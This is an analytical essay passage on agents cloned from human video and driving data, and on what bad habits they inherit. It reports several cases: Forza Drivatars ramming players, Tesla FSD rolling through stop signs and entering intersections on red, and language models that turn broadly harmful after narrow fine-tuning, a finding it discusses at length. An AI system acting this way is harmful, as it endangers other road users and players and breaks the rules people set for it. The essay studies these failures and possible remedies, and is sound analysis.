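| Observer's forecast that the agent will take the animals | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.3, the true rate | 0.61 |
| 0.5, no idea either way | 0.69 |
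| 0.1, expecting a considerate player | 0.76 |

The loss of 0.61 comes from the agent's own randomness, so even a perfect observer could not avoid it. Any loss beyond that measures how badly the observer misjudged the agent. In this example, the observer who assumes the agent is considerate does worse than the one who has no idea. An agent that looks human could therefore be harder to predict than one that looks strange, if its appearance leads people to expect restraint that it lacks.

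To test whether pretraining on human video makes agents predictable to people, researchers would need to compare at least three kinds of player: people, a cloned agent, and an agent of similar skill trained only on reward. Similar skill matters here, as in the harm question, because anyone can predict that a random agent won't finish a house, and that kind of predictability isn't very useful. If the pretraining works as hoped, observers who have only ever watched people should predict the cloned agent nearly as well as they predict people, and clearly better than the agent trained on reward.

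A second group of observers could first spend an hour watching each agent. If they could then predict the reward-trained agent just as well as the cloned one, the cloned agent's only advantage would be that people learn to predict it sooner, which might not matter much for a machine they use every day. Some of the test moments should also come from situations missing from the training footage, such as a pen with a broken gate or a villager blocking the only door, because a disposition has to hold in unfamiliar situations too. The cost need not be prohibitive, since BASALT's organisers spent just under $15,000 on their judges.

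## Cheating and griefing in gameplay video, and ways to train them out

Some players cheat, exploit bugs or engage in griefing, which means deliberately spoiling a game for other people, for example by destroying what they built. An agent that copies players faithfully will copy this too. Baker and colleagues raised this risk for later models but expected little trouble from their own Minecraft agent. They noted that some players in the web videos might have used blocks to write offensive messages, and that the agent could in principle learn to do the same, but they thought such behaviour was too rare for this to be likely.

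Rarity gives only partial protection, because much griefing takes little skill. Writing a word in blocks takes a long run of correct placements, and an agent that seldom manages to make a crafting table would probably fail at it. But to break a neighbour's window, the agent only has to hold down the attack key, and it had plenty of practice at that from chopping trees. The choice of footage probably gave more protection, since the team had rejected videos labelled as multiplayer.

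The button-press filter that Magne and colleagues used for NitroGen would keep footage of a griefer who presses many buttons and drop footage of a polite player who stands still. Some of NitroGen's footage comes from speedrunners, who often use glitches to skip parts of a game. Glitches are usually allowed in a solo speedrun, but the same button presses could count as cheating in an online match. An agent that sees only one frame at a time may be unable to tell which rules apply.

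### Forza's cloned drivers

There is little direct evidence of bad conduct in agents trained on video, partly because their developers have mostly measured skill. The clearest case of agents picking up bad habits from the players they imitate comes from the racing series Forza, but those agents learned from telemetry, the game's own data on how people drive, rather than from video.

Since 2005, Forza games have included Drivatars, computer-controlled opponents that originally imitated real players. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) explains that one layer of software could already follow the fastest line round a track, and the Drivatar adjusted it to drive like a particular person. From Forza Motorsport 5 in 2013, the system learned online from players' races.

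That game's director, Dan Greenawalt, said it could learn brake-checking, in which a driver brakes sharply in front of a car that is following closely. In an interview quoted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 Interview Game Director Talks Drivatar Customization More*, he said the system did not need to know what the manoeuvre was. If, hypothetically, 300,000 players in a million did it, the system would learn on which tracks they did it and whether they did it to their friends. He presented this kind of learning as an attraction of the game.

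Ten years later the developer, Turn 10, gave up on imitation. According to Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive Like* (2023), creative director Chris Esaki said the team had "ripped it all out" because Drivatars trained on players who crashed into other cars were unsafe to race against. Earlier games had needed a setting to limit the Drivatars' aggression. Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI That Can Keep Up With* (2023) gives the same reason for the change. The new Drivatars used machine learning to master each combination of track, car and weather, and took only their car designs and driver suits from players. In a demonstration, one was 13 seconds faster round a track than the previous game's hardest opponent.

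This is good evidence that clones can pass on bad conduct in a product people use. But neither account gives collision rates, so it isn't clear whether the Drivatars hit other cars more often than the players they copied. Some collisions may have had nothing to do with copied aggression, since Greenawalt said in 2013 that many players cut in front of a Drivatar, slammed on the brakes and got hit.

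Training without imitation does not guarantee sportsmanlike behaviour either. Sony AI trained its racing agent, GT Sophy, by reward, and a week before a race against people in July 2021 its developers found it "too combative". They adjusted the training and selected new agents. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* reports that these still committed two collision offences in the event, compared with one by the human drivers. Turn 10 Studios also had to keep working on its new system, and its *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) lists better overtaking and less unnecessary braking among the improvements since launch.

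A more recent case shows how hard it can be to find the cause of bad behavior. In 2026, players of Forza Horizon 6 complained about a Drivatar called bowie knife99 that routinely rammed them, according to Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME*. Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System* claims that the game's Drivatars learned from scratch without human data, while Gizchina's *Forza Horizon 6 Has a Villain* claims that they learned from real players. The ramming doesn't show which account is right, because either kind of training could produce it.

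### How often a clone would grief

Suppose 1% of players grief whenever they get the chance, the other 99% never do, and each game offers 100 chances. A clone trained on their play might imitate one kind of player for the whole game, in which case it griefs in about 1% of games. Or it might have an independent 1% probability of griefing at each chance. The probability that it never griefs in a game is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it griefs at least once in about 63% of games. A clone could also fall between these extremes.

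| How often the clone chooses a kind of player | Games with any griefing | Average griefing acts in those games |
|---|---|---|
| Once a game | 1% | 100 |
| Every 50 chances | 2% | 50 |
| Every 10 chances | 10% | 10 |
| At every chance | 63% | 1.6 |

All four clones average one act of griefing per game, but they are not equally easy to play alongside. Someone who has played peacefully for half an hour is probably not a griefer, and people rely on this when they leave a house unguarded. If a clone decides independently at each opportunity whether to grief, half an hour of peaceful play doesn't help predict what it will do in the next minute.

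Behavioural cloning favours the first row of the table, provided the policy can see the whole game so far. The policy with the lowest loss predicts each action from everything that came before, which includes evidence of what kind of player is acting. In this example, a single chance to grief is enough to tell whether a player is a griefer. Real griefers are less consistent, so the evidence builds up gradually. If they took only half their chances, five peaceful choices in a row would lower the probability that a player is a griefer from 1% to about 0.03%. A well-trained policy's probability of griefing would fall accordingly.

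Many agents see much less than a whole game. NitroGen receives one frame, and a clone built at Microsoft, described below, receives about three seconds of play. Such an agent can't use actions it no longer sees to keep behaving like the same kind of player, which pushes it towards the last row. But the screen still shows some effects of earlier actions. A player holding explosives in a neighbour's half-wrecked kitchen is probably a griefer, and one tending a wheat field probably isn't. A clone with a short memory should therefore grief in between 1% and 63% of games, depending on how much the picture reveals. An agent like Lumine 2, which remembers several minutes of play, should be closer to 1%.

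A longer memory could make accidents worse, though. Suppose an agent breaks a neighbour's fence by mistake. If most people who broke fences in the recordings were griefers, an agent that remembers breaking the fence may keep acting like one. Footage of considerate players making the same mistake and repairing the damage would help prevent this.

How a policy picks its actions also matters. According to AI and Games, the original Drivatar weighed several options and took the one it was most confident the player would choose. Such a policy would never grief in this example, because peaceful play is always more likely. But if 60% of players cut a certain corner, it would cut that corner on every lap.

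### Whether bad conduct would spread

The example assumes that an agent that copies griefing will do nothing worse. But research since 2025 suggests that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can also lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some explain it by saying that the model has acquired an evil persona. If they are right, and if the same thing happens in agents, an agent that learned to wreck houses in Minecraft might also behave badly in quite different settings.

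Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training the model on harmful data, they measured how far each test question lay from that data in the model's internal representation. The closer the question, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The format of the training data also made a large difference. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another. These results suggest that bad conduct spreads mostly to situations that the model already represents as similar to the training examples.

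Li and colleagues studied language models, so applying their result to agents trained on video is conjecture. For the effect to carry over, an agent's network would have to represent griefing in different settings as similar. Language models are trained on many descriptions and condemnations of sabotage, which may lead them to represent a smashed fence and a rammed car as related. A network trained only to predict button presses is less likely to represent the two as related, because they look different and usually involve different buttons. An agent built on a language model therefore seems more likely to show the effect.

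The bad conduct would probably also have to dominate some stage of the training. Emergent misalignment appears when developers fine-tune a finished model on a harmful dataset, but griefers may be a small minority in a large collection of gameplay. Fine-tuning a general game-playing agent on footage from a server where everyone griefs would be a closer equivalent.

Researchers could test whether griefing learned in one game carries over to others by fine-tuning two copies of an agent. One copy would train on footage of griefing in a single game, and the other on footage of players knocking down their own buildings, which involves many of the same button presses. If the first copy then treated other players worse than the second did in different games, and did so most in situations its network represented as closest to the griefing footage, that would be good evidence that griefing carries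 over.

### Filtering and labels

The simplest remedy is to keep bad conduct out of the training data. In ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*, Greenawalt says the system was not allowed to record players driving backwards or doing donuts on the track. Software can easily detect both. Ramming is harder to filter because a record of two cars colliding may not show who was at fault.

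People also disagree about what counts as bad conduct. Greenawalt described cutting corners as something fast, clean drivers do, and said the Drivatar had learned to do it "appropriately". Gamer Matters lists corner-cutting as an example of Forza players' misbehavior.

Even with a good filter, a clone with a short memory may still grief often. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the griefers in the earlier example, which cuts their share of the footage to about 0.1%. A clone that imitates one kind of player for a whole game would then grief in about 0.1% of games. A clone that forgets which kind it was imitating, and picks again at each of 100 chances to grief, would still grief in about 10% of games.

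Filtering can also remove behaviour worth learning. If developers delete every match that contains a griefer, they lose the footage of other players defending themselves, repairing the damage or leaving, so the agent will have no examples of how to respond to griefing.

Developers could instead keep the footage and label each recording by type of player, such as "considerate" or "griefer". A policy trained with these labels as input learns how each type acts, and developers set the label to "considerate" when the agent plays.

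Forza Motorsport 5 derived its seven difficulty levels from the way real players drove. Greenawalt said that faster drivers were cleaner and smoother but also cut more corners, so a player who chose faster opponents got more corner-cutting. Developers would need to label speed and corner-cutting separately to get fast drivers who stay on the track.

The agent also has to follow the label. Baker and colleagues described their Minecraft agent as only "weakly steerable" when they trained it to respond to players' spoken commentary. If the labels do work, anyone who can change them can make the agent behave like a griefer. A game designer who wants a villain might welcome that, but it would be a serious weakness in a robot.

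### Narrowing three routes to one

In preference training, people or a program compare pairs of the agent's own attempts, and further training makes the preferred kind more common. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied this chatbot training procedure to a clone. They argue that a clone of general gameplay will inevitably pick up the habits of "novice or malicious players", much as a language model picks up toxic text. However, their experiment dealt with a harmless behavior, the direction players run at the start of a match in Bleeding Edge, the combat game that Microsoft had used in its navigation tests.

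Each team begins on a small island with three jumppads, which launch players onto different parts of the main island. Players may choose a pad according to where their opponents are. Reaching a pad takes about ten seconds. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

Jelley and colleagues first trained a policy with 103 million weights to imitate 9,875 hours of play from 8,788 matches. The game's servers had recorded the players' controller inputs, so the team did not need an inverse dynamics model. The policy received only the images on the screen. In 1,000 trials it reached a pad 56% of the time, while a random agent never did. Like the human players, it favoured the middle pad. The team attributes many of the policy's failures to distribution shift. They tested it with one character, although the recordings featured thirteen, and started each trial with an empty memory,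 while the recordings included what happened before the run.

They then trained the clone further on 300 successful runs with the test character, 100 to each pad. Afterward, it reached a pad 89% of the time and used the three pads more evenly. A network trained only on those 300 runs failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the clone.

The team also noticed that after missing a pad and hitting the wall behind it, the pretrained agent could turn round and try again, although none of the 300 runs showed anyone doing so. The agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that untidy recordings of ordinary play can teach an agent to recover from mistakes, which is a reason not to filter them too strictly.

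Next, the team recorded 2,400 of the fine-tuned agent's own runs and used 1,000 of them to train a reward model, a network that gives each run a score. A simple program stood in for human judges. It ranked runs to the chosen pad first, runs to another pad second and failed runs last, and it preferred faster runs within each group. Training adjusted the scores r so that the following formula matched the program's choices as closely as possible:

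P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If run A scores two points more than run B, for example, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. The best reward models reused the agent's own network to interpret the screen. Trained on about 100 comparisons, which a person could make in less than an hour, they agreed with the program on more than 90% of new pairs.

The agent then practised for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, while reinforcement learning made high-scoring runs more likely. It learned to go to the left pad consistently when that was the target, but succeeded only about 40% of the time when the target was the right pad, even though it had the same amount of practice and the two tasks look equally difficult.

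The earlier training on 300 runs caused the problem by making the agent's routes less varied. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began at the starting points on the right-hand side of the island, so in about half of its practice runs it almost never did what would have earned the full reward. When the team instead applied the preference training to the original clone, whose routes were more varied, the difference between left and right was smaller, but the agent learned more slowly and ended up less reliable.

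The lopsided routes also caused errors in some of the reward models. One type used a random, untrained encoding of the screen instead of the agent's network. Its accuracy for the right pad fell to around 20% as the team gave it more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. Similarly, if griefers in the data mostly attacked wooden houses, a reward model meant to discourage griefing might give low scores to any visit to a wooden house.

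The team solved the problem with the right pad by adding another round of cloning before the practice, in which they trained the agent to imitate the 20% of its own runs with the highest scores from the reward model. The practice then brought its success rate close to 100% for either pad.

Training out griefing would avoid one of these difficulties, because peaceful play, the behaviour to reinforce, is already common. But the reward model's training data may not include rare misconduct. Jelley and colleagues compared every run in a set with every other, so 100 comparisons require only about 15 runs. If 1% of runs include griefing, there is an 86% chance that 15 runs include none, in which case the reward model learns nothing about it. Developers would have to provoke griefing, for instance by repeatedly starting the agent next to an unguarded house.

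The agent that almost always goes to its assigned pad is easier to predict than the clone it came from, but less like the players, who use all three pads. The preference training made it predictable, while training on human play had mainly taught it how to reach the pads.

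## Tesla's driving network and the stop signs people roll through

In January 2024, Tesla began sending customers version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its first release of software that had learned to drive from video of human driving. According to Fortune (2024), this release went to a small group in the United States. Despite its name, the version of FSD that Tesla sells to car owners only assists the driver, who must watch the road at all times and is responsible for obeying traffic law.

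### From written rules to video clips

Earlier versions of Tesla's driving software identified lane markings, pedestrians, vehicles and signals in the camera images, then applied rules engineers wrote by hand. These rules included stopping at red lights and not crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, according to *Cars that learn from humans*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Engineers needed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply these rules to complicated streets.

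The Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff described the new approach to Musk as "like ChatGPT, but for cars". Tesla would collect data on how people acted in difficult traffic and train a network to act the same way. A Tesla can record its driver's steering and pedal use along with the video, so the company presumably didn't need an inverse dynamics model.

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, citing the biography, reports that by early 2023 the network had analysed 10 million clips taken from the best drivers Tesla could find. Musk told the employees who reviewed the footage to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". That standard probably favours smooth driving over strict legality, since few passengers would rate a driver higher for making a full stop at an empty intersection.

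Shroff showed Musk a car steering around bins, debris and fallen traffic cones, even where this meant breaking a rule. A network trained to imitate human drivers can learn such exceptions from them, without programmers having to anticipate each one. But it also learns unjustified exceptions, because nothing in a video clip shows whether the driver had a good reason to break the rule.

The change happened in stages. Shroff first described the network as working alongside the rules, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla kept hand-written code for motorway driving until the end of September 2024, months after replacing it in cities. Anyone who blames imitation for a Tesla's behavior therefore needs to know which software version the car was running and what kind of road it was on.

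### The stop sign in Palo Alto

In August 2023, before the release, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team. Musk said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or giving cyclists room, and EV A2Z quotes him as saying it was "just doing what people do".

At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but never halted, and it drove over the painted stop marker. Elluswamy explained that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops and that Tesla had trained the system to make them.

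Imitation is the most likely explanation. The drivers in the data habitually rolled through stop signs, and Tesla had removed the rule against it. The car also slowed down, so it had probably detected the sign. The 0.5% figure is Tesla's own, though. It depends on how slowly a car must be moving to count as stopped, and many drivers would say they had stopped while still creeping forward at 1 mph.

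Imitation explains another incident on the same drive less well. Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo* reports that twenty minutes in, the car lurched towards an intersection on a red light and Musk had to take over. Clips of good drivers would very rarely show a car doing this.

### Why cloning copies the habit, and how selection changes it

Suppose Elluswamy's figure is right, and treat each approach to a stop sign as a choice between stopping and rolling through. A policy that stops with probability p then has an average cloning loss of

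−0.005 ln p − 0.995 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.005. At that point the loss is 0.03. A policy that stopped 99 times in 100 would have a loss of 4.58, about 145 times as high, so training would push it firmly towards rolling. More footage of the same kind would not help, because it would only give the network a more exact estimate of the habit. Choosing skilled drivers helps only if they stop more often than others do.

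Developers can make the car stop fully more often by giving full stops more weight in training or by deleting rolling stops from the data. The table shows how much extra weight full stops would need. Its last column gives the average loss of an observer who knows exactly how often the car stops and forecasts accordingly, scored the same way as the forecasts in the proposed Minecraft test.

| Rolling stops that one full stop counts for | How often the clone stops | Loss of the best forecast |
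|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.19 |
| 199 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 19,701 | 99% | 0.06 |

Giving full stops a little extra weight in training barely changes how often a clone stops. If Tesla had a million recorded approaches to stop signs and wanted a clone that stops 99% of the time, it could train on all 5,000 full stops and only about 50 of the 995,000 rolling ones.

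The last column shows that a clone is very easy to predict if it faithfully copies drivers who roll through stop signs, because it nearly always rolls. A thoroughly corrected clone is also easy to predict. The hardest to predict is a half-corrected clone that stops at about half the signs for no visible reason. If Tesla had already started training the network to make full stops by August 2023, the car in the livestream may have been partly corrected.

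A network trained on selected examples can also learn whatever else those examples have in common. If most drivers who stop fully do so because another car is crossing in front of them, the network may learn to stop for traffic and still roll through empty intersections. To prevent this, developers would have to find clips of people who stopped with nobody around, which are presumably even rarer. The network might also learn to wait as long as drivers wait for crossing traffic. An owner who reviewed the released version 12 for Torque News complained that it waited too long at stop signs. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the extra training had an effect, perhaps a stronger one than Tesla wanted.

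A car corrected in this way still learns from people how to stop, but how often it stops now reflects what regulators demanded (an injunctive norm) rather than what drivers in the footage usually do (a descriptive norm).

### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Teslas had rolled through stop signs before version 12, but for a different reason. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars over a "rolling stop" function it had introduced in October 2020. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), engineers designed the function to take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

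The car would roll through a stop sign only if the driver had enabled the function, visibility was sufficient, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop. Motor Authority adds that drivers had to select the Assertive mode rather than Chill or Average. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk said there had been no safety issues and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear.

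Tesla programmed the 2022 behaviour rather than having the cars learn it from video. Its engineers may well have got the idea from human drivers, much as the designers of the Bleeding Edge navigation agent decided for themselves which movements looked human. An onlooker would have had difficulty telling whether the roll was programmed or learned.

The two differ more for the person in the driver's seat. An owner who knew the conditions could predict when the car would roll, and Tesla could end the behaviour by disabling the function in an update. A network has no such list of conditions and no single function to disable, so the car's owner can learn how it will behave only by watching it, and may have to start again when Tesla retrains the network.

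A larger recall in February 2023 is another reason to be cautious about inferring inheritance. It covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) lists faults including incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to follow speed limits. Human drivers do all of these things, but the recall came almost a year before customers received version 12, so software can break the law in humanlike ways without having copied human drivers.

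### The federal investigation

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, 14 of them about crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The investigation includes cars with the older beta software, so some of the incidents may predate the video-trained network.

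Many of the reports are about red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red, in at least some cases after stopping completely, and collided with other vehicles. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the case, claims investigators inferred from this that the cars had detected the light but made a wrong decision. NHTSA's document does not draw that conclusion, and some of the complaints it summarizes describe cars that failed to detect the signal correctly.

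Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. If the cars had learned a general tendency to run red lights, the violations should be spread over many intersections. The cluster suggests that something about that intersection caused the software's errors, such as a hard-to-read signal or a mistake in the map.

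Imitation could have contributed less directly. American drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after stopping, and drivers waiting at a light often set off when the cars beside them do. A network trained to copy them might learn to stop and then go, or to go when neighbouring cars go, without learning how the light affects what drivers do. It would then break the law where the drivers in its footage did not. This would be a failure of imitation, and someone who expected the car to behave like a person would find it harder to foresee.

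Other reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes or crossed double yellow lines. People sometimes cross the line to get round a stopped lorry, so copying may explain part of this. It is a poor explanation for cars that tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs, because good drivers very rarely do that. The reports also describe cars misusing turn-only lanes, a problem that the early 2023 recall covered too.

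Complaints are a biased way to look for inherited habits, because drivers report what alarms them. An owner who rolls through stop signs is unlikely to write to a regulator when the car does the same, so habits the car shares with its owner could be common yet almost absent from NHTSA's files. Tesla says its customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, according to Sina, but the 58 reports can't be converted into a violation rate because nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

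Part of NHTSA's investigation is about predictability, specifically whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver has no time to step in. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and had added violations at railway crossings to the investigation.

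For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla was to state what the system perceived, whether that perception was correct, whether the map disagreed, and what the car planned to do. These answers should show whether the car mistook red for green or recognised red and went anyway. If it recognised red, investigators would still have to check how people drove in similar training clips before they could attribute the violation to imitation.

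In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA extended Tesla's deadlines to reply several times and gave it until 17 April for the last of the crash narratives. In September 2026, Sina reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of such an investigation, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

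### Trains, glare and school zones

Some other incidents are more easily explained by what the cameras failed to detect than by imitation of human drivers. A passenger in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin told Fortune (2025) that the car tried to cross a railway line as a locomotive approached. "The robotaxi did not see that," he said, and the safety observer on board stopped the car. He was guessing at the cause, but if he was right, the car was probably not imitating drivers who race trains, since they have usually noticed the train.

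A separate NHTSA investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Electrek (2026) notes that FSD relies entirely on cameras, which these conditions degrade. Faulty perception is the main suspected cause of these crashes, regardless of what the network learned from drivers.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. The data do not establish whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, so the crash can't be counted as evidence that FSD inherited the habit of rolling through stop signs from human drivers.

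In the newest case, NHTSA began on 9 October 2026 to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency had not decided whether to grant the petition when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared four days after the review began.

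Imitation, misread signs and a speed margin chosen by Tesla could each explain the allegation, but each would produce different speeds. Suppose a road's speed limit drops from 35 to 20 mph when the school zone is active, and human drivers average 38 mph under the higher limit and 28 mph under the lower one.

| Cause of the speeding | Speed when the zone is active | Speed at other times |
|---|---|---|
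| Copying human drivers | 28 mph | 38 mph |
| Missing the school-zone sign | 35 mph | 35 mph |
| A setting of 5 mph over the limit | 25 mph | 40 mph |

The petitioner supplied three video links, too few to tell these patterns apart. Tesla could tell them apart with speed logs from a few dozen school zones. For now, a perception problem seems slightly more likely, because Claims Journal also carried a report in September that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Belgian signs differ from American ones, though, and the robotaxis may run different software.

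### Whether humanlike driving is easier to anticipate

Developers also have a reason to want some human habits in their cars. Google's early self-driving cars stopped completely at stop signs, braked at minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. Human drivers rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. Fortune (2015) suggests that overcautious driving may have been to blame and reports that Google set out to make the cars more humanlike by having them cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. The accidents are consistent with people failing to anticipate the cars, but 16 is a small sample, and human drivers also rear-end each other.

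Google's project became Waymo, which now gives a similar reason for making its robotaxis more assertive. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company had expected that making the cars more assertive would make them less law-abiding, but found that it didn't. Margines argued that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what others on the road expect. For example, the cars began to roll forward at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Margines also said the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist (2025) said it had not seen the data behind this claim.

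Another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, gave a more practical reason in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a person would. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving and does not isolate the effect of assertiveness.

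These are first-hand accounts of why a company wanted humanlike driving, but they are poor evidence that such driving comes from imitation. Waymo uses machine learning to make its driving "smooth and human-like" (Waymo, 2023), and says it gathers insights from human drivers. But Margines described engineers trying out particular behaviours and keeping those that worked. The engineers could choose useful human habits one at a time, whereas a model cloned from human driving starts with all of them.

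Some people who share the road with the cars found the change confusing. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its bonnet. Many human drivers do this, but Schreiber had learned to expect strict caution from a Waymo, so its more humanlike driving made it less predictable to him, at least for a while. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, said the cars sometimes get closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, so in those cases they no longer blend in.

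How predictable a car is also depends on who is predicting. A driver following a car towards a stop sign probably expects it to roll through, and may hit it if it stops dead. A pedestrian about to cross wants to know whether the car will give way, and a car that creeps forward leaves this unclear for longer than one that has clearly stopped. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with pedestrians and cars, good encounters were those whose outcome became clear early. The human habit of rolling through could therefore make a car easier for the driver behind to predict but harder for the pedestrian. Neither Google's accident count nor Waymo's statements measure how well drivers or pedestrians can predict what a car will do.

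Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop at stop signs, although one San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that a friend had seen one roll through. A commentator for Lawfare found such complete stops "unnecessary and silly", arguing that every driver understands the sign to mean something subtler. Drossler also makes rolling stops, but only when it is safe, and does not entirely trust a Waymo to judge that. A network that learned how people roll through stop signs would also have to learn to judge when it is safe, and clips in which nothing went wrong contain few examples of the cases where that judgement matters most.

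## What video shows of social norms when nobody states them

Video shows descriptive norms (what people do) directly, but it shows injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of) only where approval or disapproval has a visible effect. The two often coincide, as when most people wait their turn in a shop and think others should too. But they diverge when drivers roll through stop signs, and some admired conduct, such as stopping to help a stranger change a tyre, is rare. Because a cloned policy learns how often people do each thing, it picks up an injunctive norm only to the extent that people follow it on camera.

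### Acts that never appear

When everyone obeys a prohibition, the forbidden act doesn't appear in the footage, but neither do countless acts that nobody forbids. Suppose a developer trains an office robot on video from cameras that workers wear, and the following acts never appear in it.

| Missing act | Why it is missing | What might reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a colleague's open diary | It is forbidden | People look away from the diary or close it |
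| Walking three times round a chair before sitting down | It is pointless | Nobody would gain anything by it |
| Changing clothes | People switch the camera off first | The same person later appears in different clothes |

Behavioural cloning treats all three alike. The loss at each moment depends only on the probability that the policy gave to what the person actually did, so a missing act affects the loss only by taking probability from the recorded one. If the three acts together take 0.3% of the probability from the recorded ones, the loss rises by about 0.003, whether the policy spreads that 0.3% evenly or puts all of it on reading the diary.

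The loss is lowest when the network gives all three acts zero probability. In practice a network seldom reaches exactly zero, and the remaining probability likely goes to acts that resemble recorded ones. Reading a diary looks a lot like reading a manual, so the robot may be more likely to read a diary than to circle a chair.

More footage reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If workers in the footage had 10,000 chances to read an open diary and never did, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.03%. At that rate, a thousand robots with 100 such chances a day each would together still read 30 diaries a day.

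An observer who knows what people want can learn more from what they avoid. If the shortest way to the car park crosses a lawn, and hundreds of people in a hurry walk round it, something is probably keeping them off. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who obey them. The detour still doesn't show whether people avoid the lawn because of a rule or because of mud.

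The NormGym experiment suggests that current language models learn very little from watching others comply. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where the other agents follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Any agent can break the rule, but a red X then marks that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. In the tests that followed, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation 55.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule.

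The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this imagined rule without penalty, and revised the belief only after one of its own moves was penalized. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

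A policy cloned from video never breaks a rule during training, so it has only the two kinds of evidence that these models used least. But the comparison is loose, because the models learned from a few minutes of simulated events, while a clone has thousands of hours of footage.

### What a camera can catch

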